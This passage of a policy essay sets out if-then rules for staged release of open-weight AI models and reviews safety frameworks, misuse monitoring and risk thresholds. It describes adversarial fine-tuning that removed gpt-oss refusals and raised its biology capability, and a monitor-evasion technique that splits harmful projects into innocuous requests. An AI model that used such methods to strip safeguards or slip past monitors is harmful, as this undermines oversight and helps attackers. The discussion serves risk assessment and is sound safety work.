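Meta published the weights on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later, under the name Muse Spark Open. It may have spent that time on safety tests, but some of it may have gone to engineering, since the release came with software for running and fine-tuning the model (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). A promise about timing does not help an outsider tell how the time was used.

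By then Meta had stronger models. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 in September without saying whether it would open the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). It was also keeping a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Staying one model behind is a loose rule that is easy to check, but it sets no limit on capability, because the model Meta is willing to publish improves as its best model does.

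Dates help defenders plan their patches, and a decision deadline prevents a developer from letting a hold continue by default while it earns money from hosted access. A release rule can keep these benefits without fixing a publication date. The hypothetical developer can set the earliest day it may publish and a deadline for deciding. If it decides to proceed, it can give defenders a fixed period of notice before publication.

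The rule should also measure something besides time, and can require both the eight weeks and a minimum amount of use. If a technical fault disables fine-tuning for three of the eight weeks, the stage provides only five weeks of evidence about fine-tuning. A stage with few users may provide very little evidence however long it lasts.

### Leaks and rival releases

Outside events can disrupt the plan, as the Stable Diffusion leak did. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in early 2023, about a week after the company began giving the weights to approved researchers. Meta had vetted the recipients, but one person sharing a copy was enough to defeat the restriction.

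After a leak, withholding the official weights may hold back defenders more than anyone else, because attackers can use a stolen copy that most companies and universities will not use. This is a serious argument for publishing at once. But official publication also helps unskilled attackers, because it brings documentation, reliable copies and support from hosting companies. And a rule that a leak automatically leads to publication would let anyone who wanted the weights published, including an impatient employee, force the decision by leaking them.

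A leak should therefore trigger a hold and a new assessment with a deadline. The developer would need to find out how many people already have the weights and use that level of access as the baseline for assessing the official release. The hypothetical developer offers no downloads before week 13, so a leak from the developer before then would also mean that someone had breached its security. It should repair its security before continuing any stage.

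A rival's release of an equally capable model is different, because anyone can legally download the rival's weights and test them. If the tests show that the two models match, a halt based on marginal risk may no longer make sense. Without a definition of "equal", though, a developer in a hurry could point to a rival's good score on a coding benchmark even if its own model answers questions about pathogens far better. The rule should define equality by the same endpoints that the developer uses for its own model, measured after adversarial fine-tuning of both. A rival's announcement or hosted model should not count, since the rival can still decide not to release the weights.

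Even when a rival's released model truly matches the developer's own, a clause that permits release on that basis can weaken the rule. If two developers both have such a clause, each can use the other's last release as its new baseline, and small increases in risk can add up across their releases, as they can within one staged release. Developers can limit this by letting a rival's release affect only the conditions that concern marginal risk, and by keeping at least one halt condition that sets an absolute limit. A rival's release can also provide evidence against publishing. If people quickly use the rival's weights to cause serious harm, the developer learns something about its own model that no hosted stage could have shown.

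Karnofsky suggests that early, voluntary commitments could include an escape clause for competition, which would let a developer stop adhering if someone who doesn't adhere is close to building more capable models. He quotes METR's suggested wording, which makes this exception hard to use. The developer must have strong reason to think that others are going ahead with comparably dangerous models, and must have exhausted other ways to reduce the risk. It would also seek the US government's views, and tell its employees, its board and the authorities openly that its scaling was no longer safe. This last requirement is worth copying, because a company will hesitate to invoke an exception if it has to admit openly that it is taking a risk it had promised not to take.

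### How well published commitments have held

Anthropic's policy has the longest public record of revisions. In the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements for them. In October 2024 it stopped using prespecified evaluations and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability. It also removed the sixfold margin because it thought the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a margin should be.

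Anthropic gave up prespecified tests because they may miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests change often. These objections apply to any rule written in advance, but less to a release rule, because the hypothetical developer has to fix its tests for only one model and twelve weeks, while Anthropic was writing a policy to last for years and several generations of models.

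The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 from that July, explains that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one stopped to add safeguards and the others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened. In a statement that Firstpost reported, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

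It replaced the pledge with commitments that depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
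- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying.

Anthropic expects that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether one of these cases applies, and will then have to use its judgement. It says it would also strongly consider a pause in other circumstances. Still, the 2023 policy required a pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, while the 2026 policy firmly commits Anthropic to a delay only if there is also good evidence about other companies. Without that evidence, Anthropic is free to decide whether to delay.

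One can defend the change, since Karnofsky had described the whole approach as experimenting and prototyping, and openly revising a promise is better than quietly ignoring it. Anthropic also has an amendment procedure, under which the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, the board approves them after consulting a separate trust, and the company publishes each new version with a list of changes by the day it takes effect. This gives outsiders a clear record, but it did not stop the company from removing the promise that would have been most burdensome to keep.

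The competitive argument against halting is also weaker for a release rule than for a training rule. A developer that stops training may fall behind and lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. If it only withholds the weights, it may lose users to a rival's open model, but it can stay at the frontier because it can keep training, selling hosted access and studying its own model.

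Meta's framework bears more directly on open weights. According to Karnofsky, Meta's representatives were saying in 2024 that the company might not release weights in every case and was working on "no-go lines". Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, listed "Do not release" as the measure for a high-risk model and "Stop" for a critical-risk one. In April 2026 Meta changed these to "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations", so a high-risk rating no longer rules out a release. Meta also broadened the high-risk category, which should now cover more models. A model counts as high-risk if it could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, whereas the earlier test was mainly whether it would uniquely enable one.

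How much this matters for open weights depends on what Meta accepts as a mitigation. Meta may release a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce its risk to moderate or lower, and for open weights it commits to considering attackers who can train the model further. Such attackers could usually train away the model's refusals. If Meta keeps this commitment, "Deploy with mitigations" will often still mean withholding the weights.

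The framework also contains a much easier standard. As an example of what it would accept for biological risks, Meta gives a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80 per cent of the time on a benchmark of dangerous questions, and at least 40 per cent of the time when testers use typical attacks to get round the refusals. Meta may demand more where the form of release increases the risk. It would have to do so for downloadable weights, because a model could meet both thresholds when published but no longer meet either once someone had fine-tuned it.

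Meta treats moving a model from closed to open release as a separate event, and promises to update its public risk report promptly when it does so. It does not promise to publish the update before releasing the weights, so readers may learn the reasoning only after the weights are available to download.

### Laws that require developers to follow their frameworks

Karnofsky expected in 2024 that if-then commitments would need regulatory backing in the long run. Company frameworks have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI. SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. An EU code of practice sets a similar duty for the companies that sign it.

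None of the three appears to set its own test for moving from hosted access to published weights. A duty to follow a framework covers that decision only if the developer has put a release rule in the framework. Anthropic handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so a company's most ambitious promises need not be in the document that the state can enforce. The state might likewise be unable to enforce a release rule in a blog post.

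The EU's AI Act spares open-source models some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. For those that do, Tse and colleagues list the code of practice's main demands as evaluations, adversarial testing, reports of serious incidents and cybersecurity. Meta has refused to sign the code but remains subject to the Act. According to TechCentral.ie, the European Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and require assessments before release. A regulator could in principle require an assessment between a hosted stage and publication, but this would be at its discretion.

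These laws may also discourage developers from publishing exact thresholds. A developer that must follow whatever it publishes takes a legal risk with every threshold it sets, and it can avoid almost all of that risk by promising only to consider the evidence carefully. Regulators could counter this by requiring frameworks to include a condition for each planned stage and letting developers choose the conditions.

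### The invented developer's clauses

The hypothetical developer can now write most of its rule as if-then clauses. The lists of proceed and halt conditions are still empty, and every number is invented.

1. **Week 4.** If the developer has completed its planned observations and no halt condition is met, it opens public hosted access with fine-tuning. If the observations are incomplete, it holds.
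2. **Week 12.** If every proceed condition is met and no halt condition is met, the developer announces that it will publish the weights, and publishes them seven days later.
3. **Halt.** If a halt condition is met at any time before publication, the developer halts, even if every proceed condition is also met.
4. **Inconclusive evidence.** If neither clause 2 nor clause 3 applies at week 12, the developer holds for four weeks and states on the first day what evidence it lacks. It may extend the hold once. If the evidence is still inconclusive at week 20, it halts.
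5. **Dates.** The developer announces no publication date before it has decided to proceed.
6. **Leak.** If the weights leak, the developer holds, warns defenders within 24 hours and publishes a new risk assessment within 14 days. A leak never counts as meeting a proceed condition.
7. **Rival release.** If another developer publishes weights that match the model on every capability endpoint after adversarial fine-tuning, the developer uses them as the baseline for marginal risk at its next decision. Absolute limits stay the same.
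8. **Same model.** The developer publishes only the version that it hosted in the public stage. If it changes the model, it repeats the tests that the change could affect.
9. **Amendment.** The developer publishes any change to the rule with its reasons. A stricter rule takes effect at once. A looser one takes effect after 30 days and applies only to stages that begin after that.

Clause 8 closes an easily overlooked gap, since developers often release the weights of a smaller or altered version of the model they hosted. Under Clause 9, a developer can still loosen the rule after a halt, but it must wait 30 days and then run another stage under the new rule. Changing a rule after seeing results also weakens the evidence, even with a waiting period.

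The clauses would have settled part of the dispute in the first section, where three of 30 users trained away the model's refusals in week 9. If the developer had listed the removal of refusals as a halt condition, it would have halted that week. If it had not, and the results at week 12 met neither the halt nor the proceed conditions, it would have held until week 16 and stated what it still needed to know, such as what the three altered versions could do.

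## Choosing the observations that count

The hypothetical developer's rule refers to proceed and halt conditions that the developer has not yet written. The developer must choose its endpoints before it can set any numbers. Five kinds are available while the weights are still private: the capabilities of the model as served to users, its capabilities after adversarial fine-tuning, the durability of its safeguards, misuse during hosted access, and the readiness of defenders.

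A good endpoint has four properties:

- The developer can measure it before the stage ends.
- It has a known denominator. Four cases of misuse are alarming among 50 accounts and less so among 50,000, and they are hard to interpret if nobody knows how many accounts the developer checked.
- It would probably register the harm if the harm were present.
- It bears on the next stage and not only on the present one.

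OpenAI's statement in 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 misuse had no denominator, because the weights of the smaller versions were already public and nobody could count the users. OpenAI would also have missed most misuse by people who kept quiet about it. The five candidates do better than that, but unevenly:

| Endpoint | Measurable within the stage | Known denominator | Would register the harm | Bears on the next stage |
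|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability as served | Yes | Yes: the test questions | Often not, because refusals hide capability | Little, once users can retrain the model |
| Capability after adversarial fine-tuning | Yes | Yes: the test tasks | Probably, if attackers are no better equipped than the testers | Yes |
| Durability of safeguards | Yes | Yes: the attacks tried | Only for those attacks | Yes, until someone shares an altered copy |
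| Misuse during hosted access | Partly | Only for accounts that someone reviewed | Often not | Partly, because nobody monitors downloaded copies |
| Readiness of defenders | For hacking, partly; for biology, hardly | Yes, if the developer fixes a list in advance | No: it measures protection | Yes |

### The model as served

The simplest endpoint is a test of the hosted model with its safeguards on. The developer asks several hundred dangerous questions and counts the correct answers and the refusals. Recent open-weight releases had relied on this method, but Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that it has a key flaw, because it tests the released version and a determined attacker would retrain the model first.

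OpenAI's gpt-oss shows how refusals can lower a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities. On a set of long questions about creating a biological threat, the released version scored about zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored roughly 20 per cent. After OpenAI trained the refusals away, the model outscored the experts.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with intact safeguards and the same model without them. They measured it for biochemistry and hacking in open-weight Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that it was wider in larger models. A test of the served model is therefore likely to be most misleading for large models, where the decision about the weights matters most.

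If people can get seriously dangerous help from the model while its safeguards are on, the developer can halt without further testing.

### OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward.

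To remove the refusals, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0 per cent, and with some care the researchers preserved the model's general abilities. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version learned to search the web and trained on existing biology datasets, expert material and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. The hacking version trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

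They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The table combines their biology results with expert scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

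| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | About level with all three |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to look up | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median) | Below | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
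| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Clearly ahead of all three |

SecureBio, a nonprofit, ran four further biology tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking. On professional-level challenges, its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, misused tools or stopping too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably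 couldn't.

OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field and that releasing it might add a little biological capability to what open-weight models already offered. These results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

### How far to trust the method

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with the rival models. The comparison therefore overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss, which strengthens the conclusion that this risk was small.

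However, their estimate of its absolute danger could be too low. They give three reasons: small training sets, simple tools and the possibility that an attacker would restore the material OpenAI had filtered out.

Small differences between scores deserve little weight. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, and it scored one point above o3 on a test of hands-on knowledge. OpenAI used the release version for the model card and found o3 ahead. A rule based on which model scored higher on that test could have led to opposite decisions for two versions of the same model.

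The set of comparison models also grew during the study. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally stronger. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were then released, and OpenAI found no significant advance once it included them in the comparison. Clause 7 of the invented rule specifies in advance which new models will count.

OpenAI showed an early draft and unpublished details of the method to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. These reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. One change was a new test of protocol errors that models could not have seen in training. This appears to be the test in the last row of the table, the only one on which gpt-oss clearly beat every other open model. Outside reviewers can therefore improve the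 choice of endpoints as well as check the results.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as necessary for assessing the worst case, but notes that few developers do it and that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that, before testing, developers describe the assumed attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans. Critics could then object, before anyone knows the result, that the assumed attacker is too weak.

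Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A proceed condition can still require the narrower finding that a specified attacker, using specified methods, failed to get the model above a specified score.

Adversarial fine-tuning is the strongest candidate for the main endpoint in the decision on the weights, because it tests what attackers will have. It can also help with the earlier decision. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that the success of some attacks that alter a model correlates with the success of unfamiliar attacks that use only its inputs.

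The test needs no users, so the hypothetical developer can run it before week 1. During the public stage, between weeks 5 and 12, thousands of people will fine-tune the model, and some will find techniques that the developer's team missed. The developer should therefore repeat the test near the end of that stage with the most effective techniques it has seen.

### Durability of safeguards

A safeguard's durability is the amount of work an attacker needs to undo it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can at most make this laborious.

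In *DETER* (2026), researchers trained models to know less about medicine, then had a simulated attacker retrain each one on medical papers. The score was the amount of text the attacker needed to restore the model's medical capability, divided by the amount needed for a model protected only by filtered training data. A score of 5 would mean that the safeguard took five times as much text to defeat as filtering alone.

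The score depends on the attacker's choices. An attacker who used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) from the one in the model's original training made slower progress, so a developer could get a misleadingly good score by simulating a weak attack. *DETER* tried several training speeds and counted the one that restored the capability soonest, and a release rule could do the same. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for such tests, also measures how capable the altered model still is, since removing the refusals achieves little if the model can no longer reason.

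Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has had mixed results. It should in principle last longer than teaching a model to refuse, because an attacker can't unlock knowledge the model never had. But the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a case in which researchers defeated it by fine-tuning a model on virus data. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for removing a whole field of science than for removing a niche topic.

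Even a high durability score is a weak reason to publish the weights, because one skilled group can share an altered copy with everyone else. The altered copy's capabilities matter more, and the adversarial fine-tuning tests measure them.

### Misuse during hosted access

Observed misuse has an advantage over any test because it comes from real people with their own aims, but it is difficult to find. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. They found no trusted standards for monitoring, and workshop participants were often unsure what to monitor. Companies can see little of how outside applications use a model's output. Participants also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic cases and gives no total from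 which to calculate how often incidents occur.

Privacy can also limit monitoring. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may block sharing. The hypothetical developer's 200 vetted organisations are likely to want such promises. Unless their contracts allow a review of how they use the model, the first stage will produce almost no evidence about misuse.

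Automated monitors reduce the work but also make mistakes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures the share of harmful conversations a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10 per cent of harmless ones. Misuse is much rarer in ordinary traffic than in a benchmark. If 10 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, a monitor with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate will flag about 1,000 harmless conversations and at most 10 harmful ones, and someone has to tell them apart. Pramod and colleagues also expect benchmark results to overstate real safety, because attackers can always invent new methods.

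In one of the techniques tested, a user splits a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. The monitors were good at separating these conversations from harmless ones overall, but poor at raising the alarm between the first harmful step and the completion of the goal. This makes the technique particularly awkward for a release rule, because a late alarm still counts towards the endpoint even though it doesn't prevent the harm.

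People who plan serious misuse may also avoid the hosted model because they know the developer can watch them. If they expect the weights within weeks, they can wait. Clause 5 of the rule, which forbids announcing a publication date before the decision, reduces the incentive to wait but doesn't remove it.

### What an absence of misuse can show

Suppose a share p of all users misuse the model, and the developer reviews n independent accounts. If the review never misses misuse, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

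(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 accounts and no misuse found, the bound is 0.1 per cent. If the review catches only a share s of misusers, the bound rises to 3/(s·n). If it catches one misuser in five, for example, the bound is 0.5 per cent, or up to 5,000 people among a million downloaders. The table applies the formula to three invented sample sizes.

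| Accounts reviewed, no misuse found | Bound if review catches every misuser | Bound if review catches one in five | In the second case, misusers among a million downloaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 7.5% | Up to 75,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | Up to 5,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% | Up to 500 |

A million is a plausible figure. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b alone at over three million a month, although one person can download a model many times.

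The bound is not an estimate. The true number of misusers could be ten, or none, and the review would have found nothing either way. The calculation also rests on four assumptions:

- Accounts are independent. One person with 40 accounts breaks this assumption.
- The reviewed accounts are a random sample of all accounts.
- The developer knows how often its review catches misuse.
- Downloaders resemble hosted users.

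The least plausible assumption is that downloaders resemble hosted users. Downloading attracts the people whom monitoring deters, so the rate of misuse among downloaders could exceed even the upper bound. People who misuse the weights will also have years to do so, while the public stage lasts only eight weeks. Finally, the bound is based on the number of people who misuse the model, although one competent attacker can matter more than thousands of incompetent ones.

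The developer can at least measure its catch rate by hiring testers to attempt misuse from ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the reviewers which ones. If the reviewers catch 10 of 50 planted attempts (invented numbers), the estimate is 20 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 10 to 34 per cent. With a catch rate of 10 per cent, the bound for 3,000 accounts doubles to 1 per cent. Real attackers may be harder to catch than hired testers, so a cautious developer would use the lower catch rate.

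The absence of confirmed serious misuse should therefore never be enough to publish the weights. But a single confirmed case can justify a halt, even if the total number of uses is unknown, because it shows that someone had the intention and the means. The developer still has to ask whether an existing model would have served that person equally well.

### Readiness of defenders

Like Thinking Machines, Tse and colleagues consider society's defences, which are one of the four dimensions they use to set a margin of safety. A release rule has to be based on something that can be counted.

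For hacking, a developer can construct an endpoint that has a denominator and fits the release schedule. Before the first stage, the developer lists, say, 50 widely used programs. The vetted organisations use the model to search these programs for security flaws and report what they find to the maintainers. The endpoint is the share of serious flaws reported by week 4 for which the maintainers have published a fix by week 12.

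Measuring readiness could also give false comfort. It covers only the flaws that the vetted organisations found, and a retrained model may find others. A published fix protects only the people who install it. Biology has hardly any comparable fixes, since new vaccines or better controls on laboratory suppliers take far longer than twelve weeks. Readiness can show that a head start is working, but it shouldn't be used to excuse a dangerous result on a capability test.

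### Combining the endpoints

Clinical trials separate primary endpoints, which are the basis for the main conclusion, from secondary endpoints, which add supporting information. A trial of a heart drug might use deaths as its primary endpoint and days in hospital as a secondary one. If the drug doesn't reduce deaths, the trial normally doesn't count as a success, even if patients spend fewer days in hospital.

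A release rule needs the same separation, and it needs to state how to combine several primary endpoints. Suppose there are five, their errors are independent, and each has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about an acceptable model. If any alarm causes a halt, the chance of wrongly halting is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 per cent. If each endpoint has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an unacceptable model, and one good result is enough to proceed, the chance of wrongly proceeding is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. Both figures shrink if the endpoints overlap, as two biology tests would, but the way they are combined still matters a great deal.

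The gpt-oss results are a real example of this. The fine-tuned model clearly beat every open rival on the unpublished protocols, but not on most of the biology tests. It would therefore have met a criterion that required a clear lead on at least one test, but not one that required a clear lead on most. OpenAI reported that the model did not clearly lead on most tests. Choosing that criterion was defensible, since every model OpenAI tested on the unpublished protocols scored below the expert threshold, but a critic could have chosen the other just as reasonably.

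Each kind of severe harm should have its own endpoint, and each endpoint should be able to cause a halt alone. If the scores were averaged, a weak hacking score could offset a strong biology score, even though an attacker who wants a pathogen does not need help with hacking. To limit false halts, the developer should keep the list of endpoints short and leave out near-duplicates.

### The invented developer's endpoints

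The hypothetical developer first writes down its assumed attacker, a team of five with three months, a million dollars for computing, and good knowledge of either biology or hacking. It then chooses four primary endpoints. All numbers are invented.

1. **Biology.** The share of 150 unpublished laboratory troubleshooting questions that the model answers correctly after adversarial fine-tuning.
2. **Hacking.** The share of 60 unpublished tasks in simulated networks that the model completes at least once in 12 attempts, after adversarial fine-tuning.
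3. **Misuse.** The number of accounts with confirmed serious misuse. The developer reviews all 200 organisations in the first stage and a random sample of 3,000 accounts in the public stage, and adds any case it learns of in another way.
4. **Detection.** The share of 100 planted misuse attempts that the developer's review catches in each stage.

It runs the biology and hacking tests before week 4 and again in week 11, the second time with the most effective techniques it has seen users try. The two secondary endpoints are the computing time an outside team needs to remove the model's refusals without badly damaging it, and the share of reported security flaws that maintainers have fixed.

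A failing result on biology, hacking or misuse is enough to cause a halt. To publish the weights at week 12, the developer needs acceptable results on biology, hacking and detection. A misuse count of zero means only that misuse has not caused a halt. Poor detection leads to a hold, because a count of zero is uninformative if misuse could have gone undetected. The developer publishes the secondary results and uses them to decide what to investigate during a hold, but good secondary results can't make up for a failure on a primary endpoint.

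## Setting the thresholds

The hypothetical developer has chosen its endpoints but not the values at which its decision changes. It can use an absolute threshold, a level of capability that no open-weight model should reach, or a marginal threshold, which limits how far a model may exceed what people can already get elsewhere.

Absolute and marginal rules can conflict, as they probably would have for gpt-oss. Zhang notes that on a test of hands-on biological knowledge, the best models in OpenAI's comparison scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, and that gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below a closed OpenAI model. An absolute rule that required open models to score well below expert level would probably have stopped the release, but a marginal rule would have allowed it because Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, which anyone could already download, did about as well.

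### The case for each

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk. If an attacker who can't get a new model has an equally good tool already, withholding the model costs the public its benefits and protects nobody. Their assessment has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises:

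1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without open models.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk of releasing the weights.
5. Analyse how hard it is to defend against that marginal risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A threshold such as "no more than 10 points above the best downloadable model" covers only the fourth step. Ten points on a test of phishing, where mail filters already stop many attacks, may matter less than three points on a test of pathogen design. A developer therefore needs a separate marginal threshold for each kind of harm. Kapoor and colleagues also found that the research on cyberattacks and bioweapons was too thin to establish the marginal risk of open models, so any number a developer picks will be partly a guess.

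An absolute threshold is simpler to apply because the developer tests only its own model, and a rival's release can't loosen the rule. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) favour fixed limits for the most severe harms in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They believe that no benefit could justify such a risk and that a developer shouldn't take it just because others already have.

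The main drawback of a fixed threshold is that, even after someone has published a model above it, it halts every later model of the same strength, although each halt protects almost nobody. The exact level is also hard to defend, because nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous when it solves 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks rather than 49 per cent.

### How a marginal baseline rises

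A marginal threshold limits how much capability each release can add, but not the total increase over several releases. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, scored 24.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Suppose every developer follows a rule that a new model may score at most 10 percentage points more than the best downloadable one. Three releases could then raise the best score to 34.4, 44.4 and 54.4 per cent without breaking the rule. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent two months after GLM-5.2. The rule would have stopped it because it gained 30 points in one release, but would have allowed an equally capable model after two intermediate releases.

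The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares a gradual build-up of small increases in risk to the story of the frog in slowly heated water. It proposes setting a stable level of tolerable risk before measuring any marginal increase. For open weights, Raman and colleagues go further and reject any policy that judges a developer's new release against its own previous one. A published model stays in the baseline permanently because, unlike a hosted model, it cannot be withdrawn.

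A developer could also freeze the baseline, for example by promising to stay within 20 points of the best model that people could download on 1 June 2026. This would turn its marginal threshold into an absolute one, because a frozen baseline plus a fixed allowance is a fixed number.

The baseline level of risk doesn't have to rise. If defenders improve faster than models do, a model with the same score poses less risk, and the *International AI Safety Report* points out that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as capabilities grow. This is a reason to reconsider a threshold from time to time, but not to move it automatically with every release, because a rival's new model is no evidence that defences have improved.

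The best closed models, which some developers may prefer as a baseline, also keep improving. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A rule that open models must stay four months behind would have allowed all of these releases, and would allow any capability four months after closed models reached it.

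Clause 7 of the invented rule already allows for both kinds of threshold, and the developer should halt if its model crosses either. If a rival publishes a model above the absolute limit, the developer can argue that its own halt has become pointless, but it would have to do so openly, by amending the rule under clause 9.

### The framework of Concordia AI and Z.ai

The risk management framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 is the most detailed attempt so far to set thresholds specifically for open weights. Tse and colleagues take their red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and their yellow lines, which give early warning, from a companion framework for frontier models in general. They then adjust the margin of safety for open weights along four dimensions:

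- **Deployment environment (E):** where and under what controls people use the model.
- **Threat source (T):** who or what could cause harm with it, from ordinary users to teams with a developer's resources.
- **Enabling capability (C):** what the model can do without safeguards, including what a well-resourced attacker could add through fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience (R):** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

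A model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. Their argument for lower thresholds follows from this. Publishing the weights makes E more varied and less controlled, and exposes the model to every type of attacker at once. If E and T rise while R stays the same, the model crosses the threshold at a lower level of C. A capability that is acceptable on a monitored server may therefore be unacceptable once anyone can download the weights.

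The argument is sound but incomplete, because open weights can also raise R by letting defenders run and adapt the model themselves. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that developers might raise their thresholds over time if the open-source community proves good at finding threats. That depends on whether defences spread faster than attackers' skills do.

The assessment places the model in one of the framework's three zones: green for publication with basic precautions, yellow for a staged or restricted release, and red for suspension. A model can be rated green only if the remaining risk is acceptable for both the original model and versions that others have maliciously fine-tuned, so refusals that an attacker can train away do not count toward a green rating.

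Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of the four dimensions in combination, and don't give a number at which a model passes from one zone to the next. This makes sense because the dimensions interact. A biology score that would be tolerable in a country where every DNA supplier screens its orders may not be in one where none does, and a fixed cut-off for C alone would not account for that difference.

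Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion. The four dimensions don't meet that standard, because two honest assessors can put the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues cite the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, but they don't say which zone the model was in or what result would have put it in the red zone.

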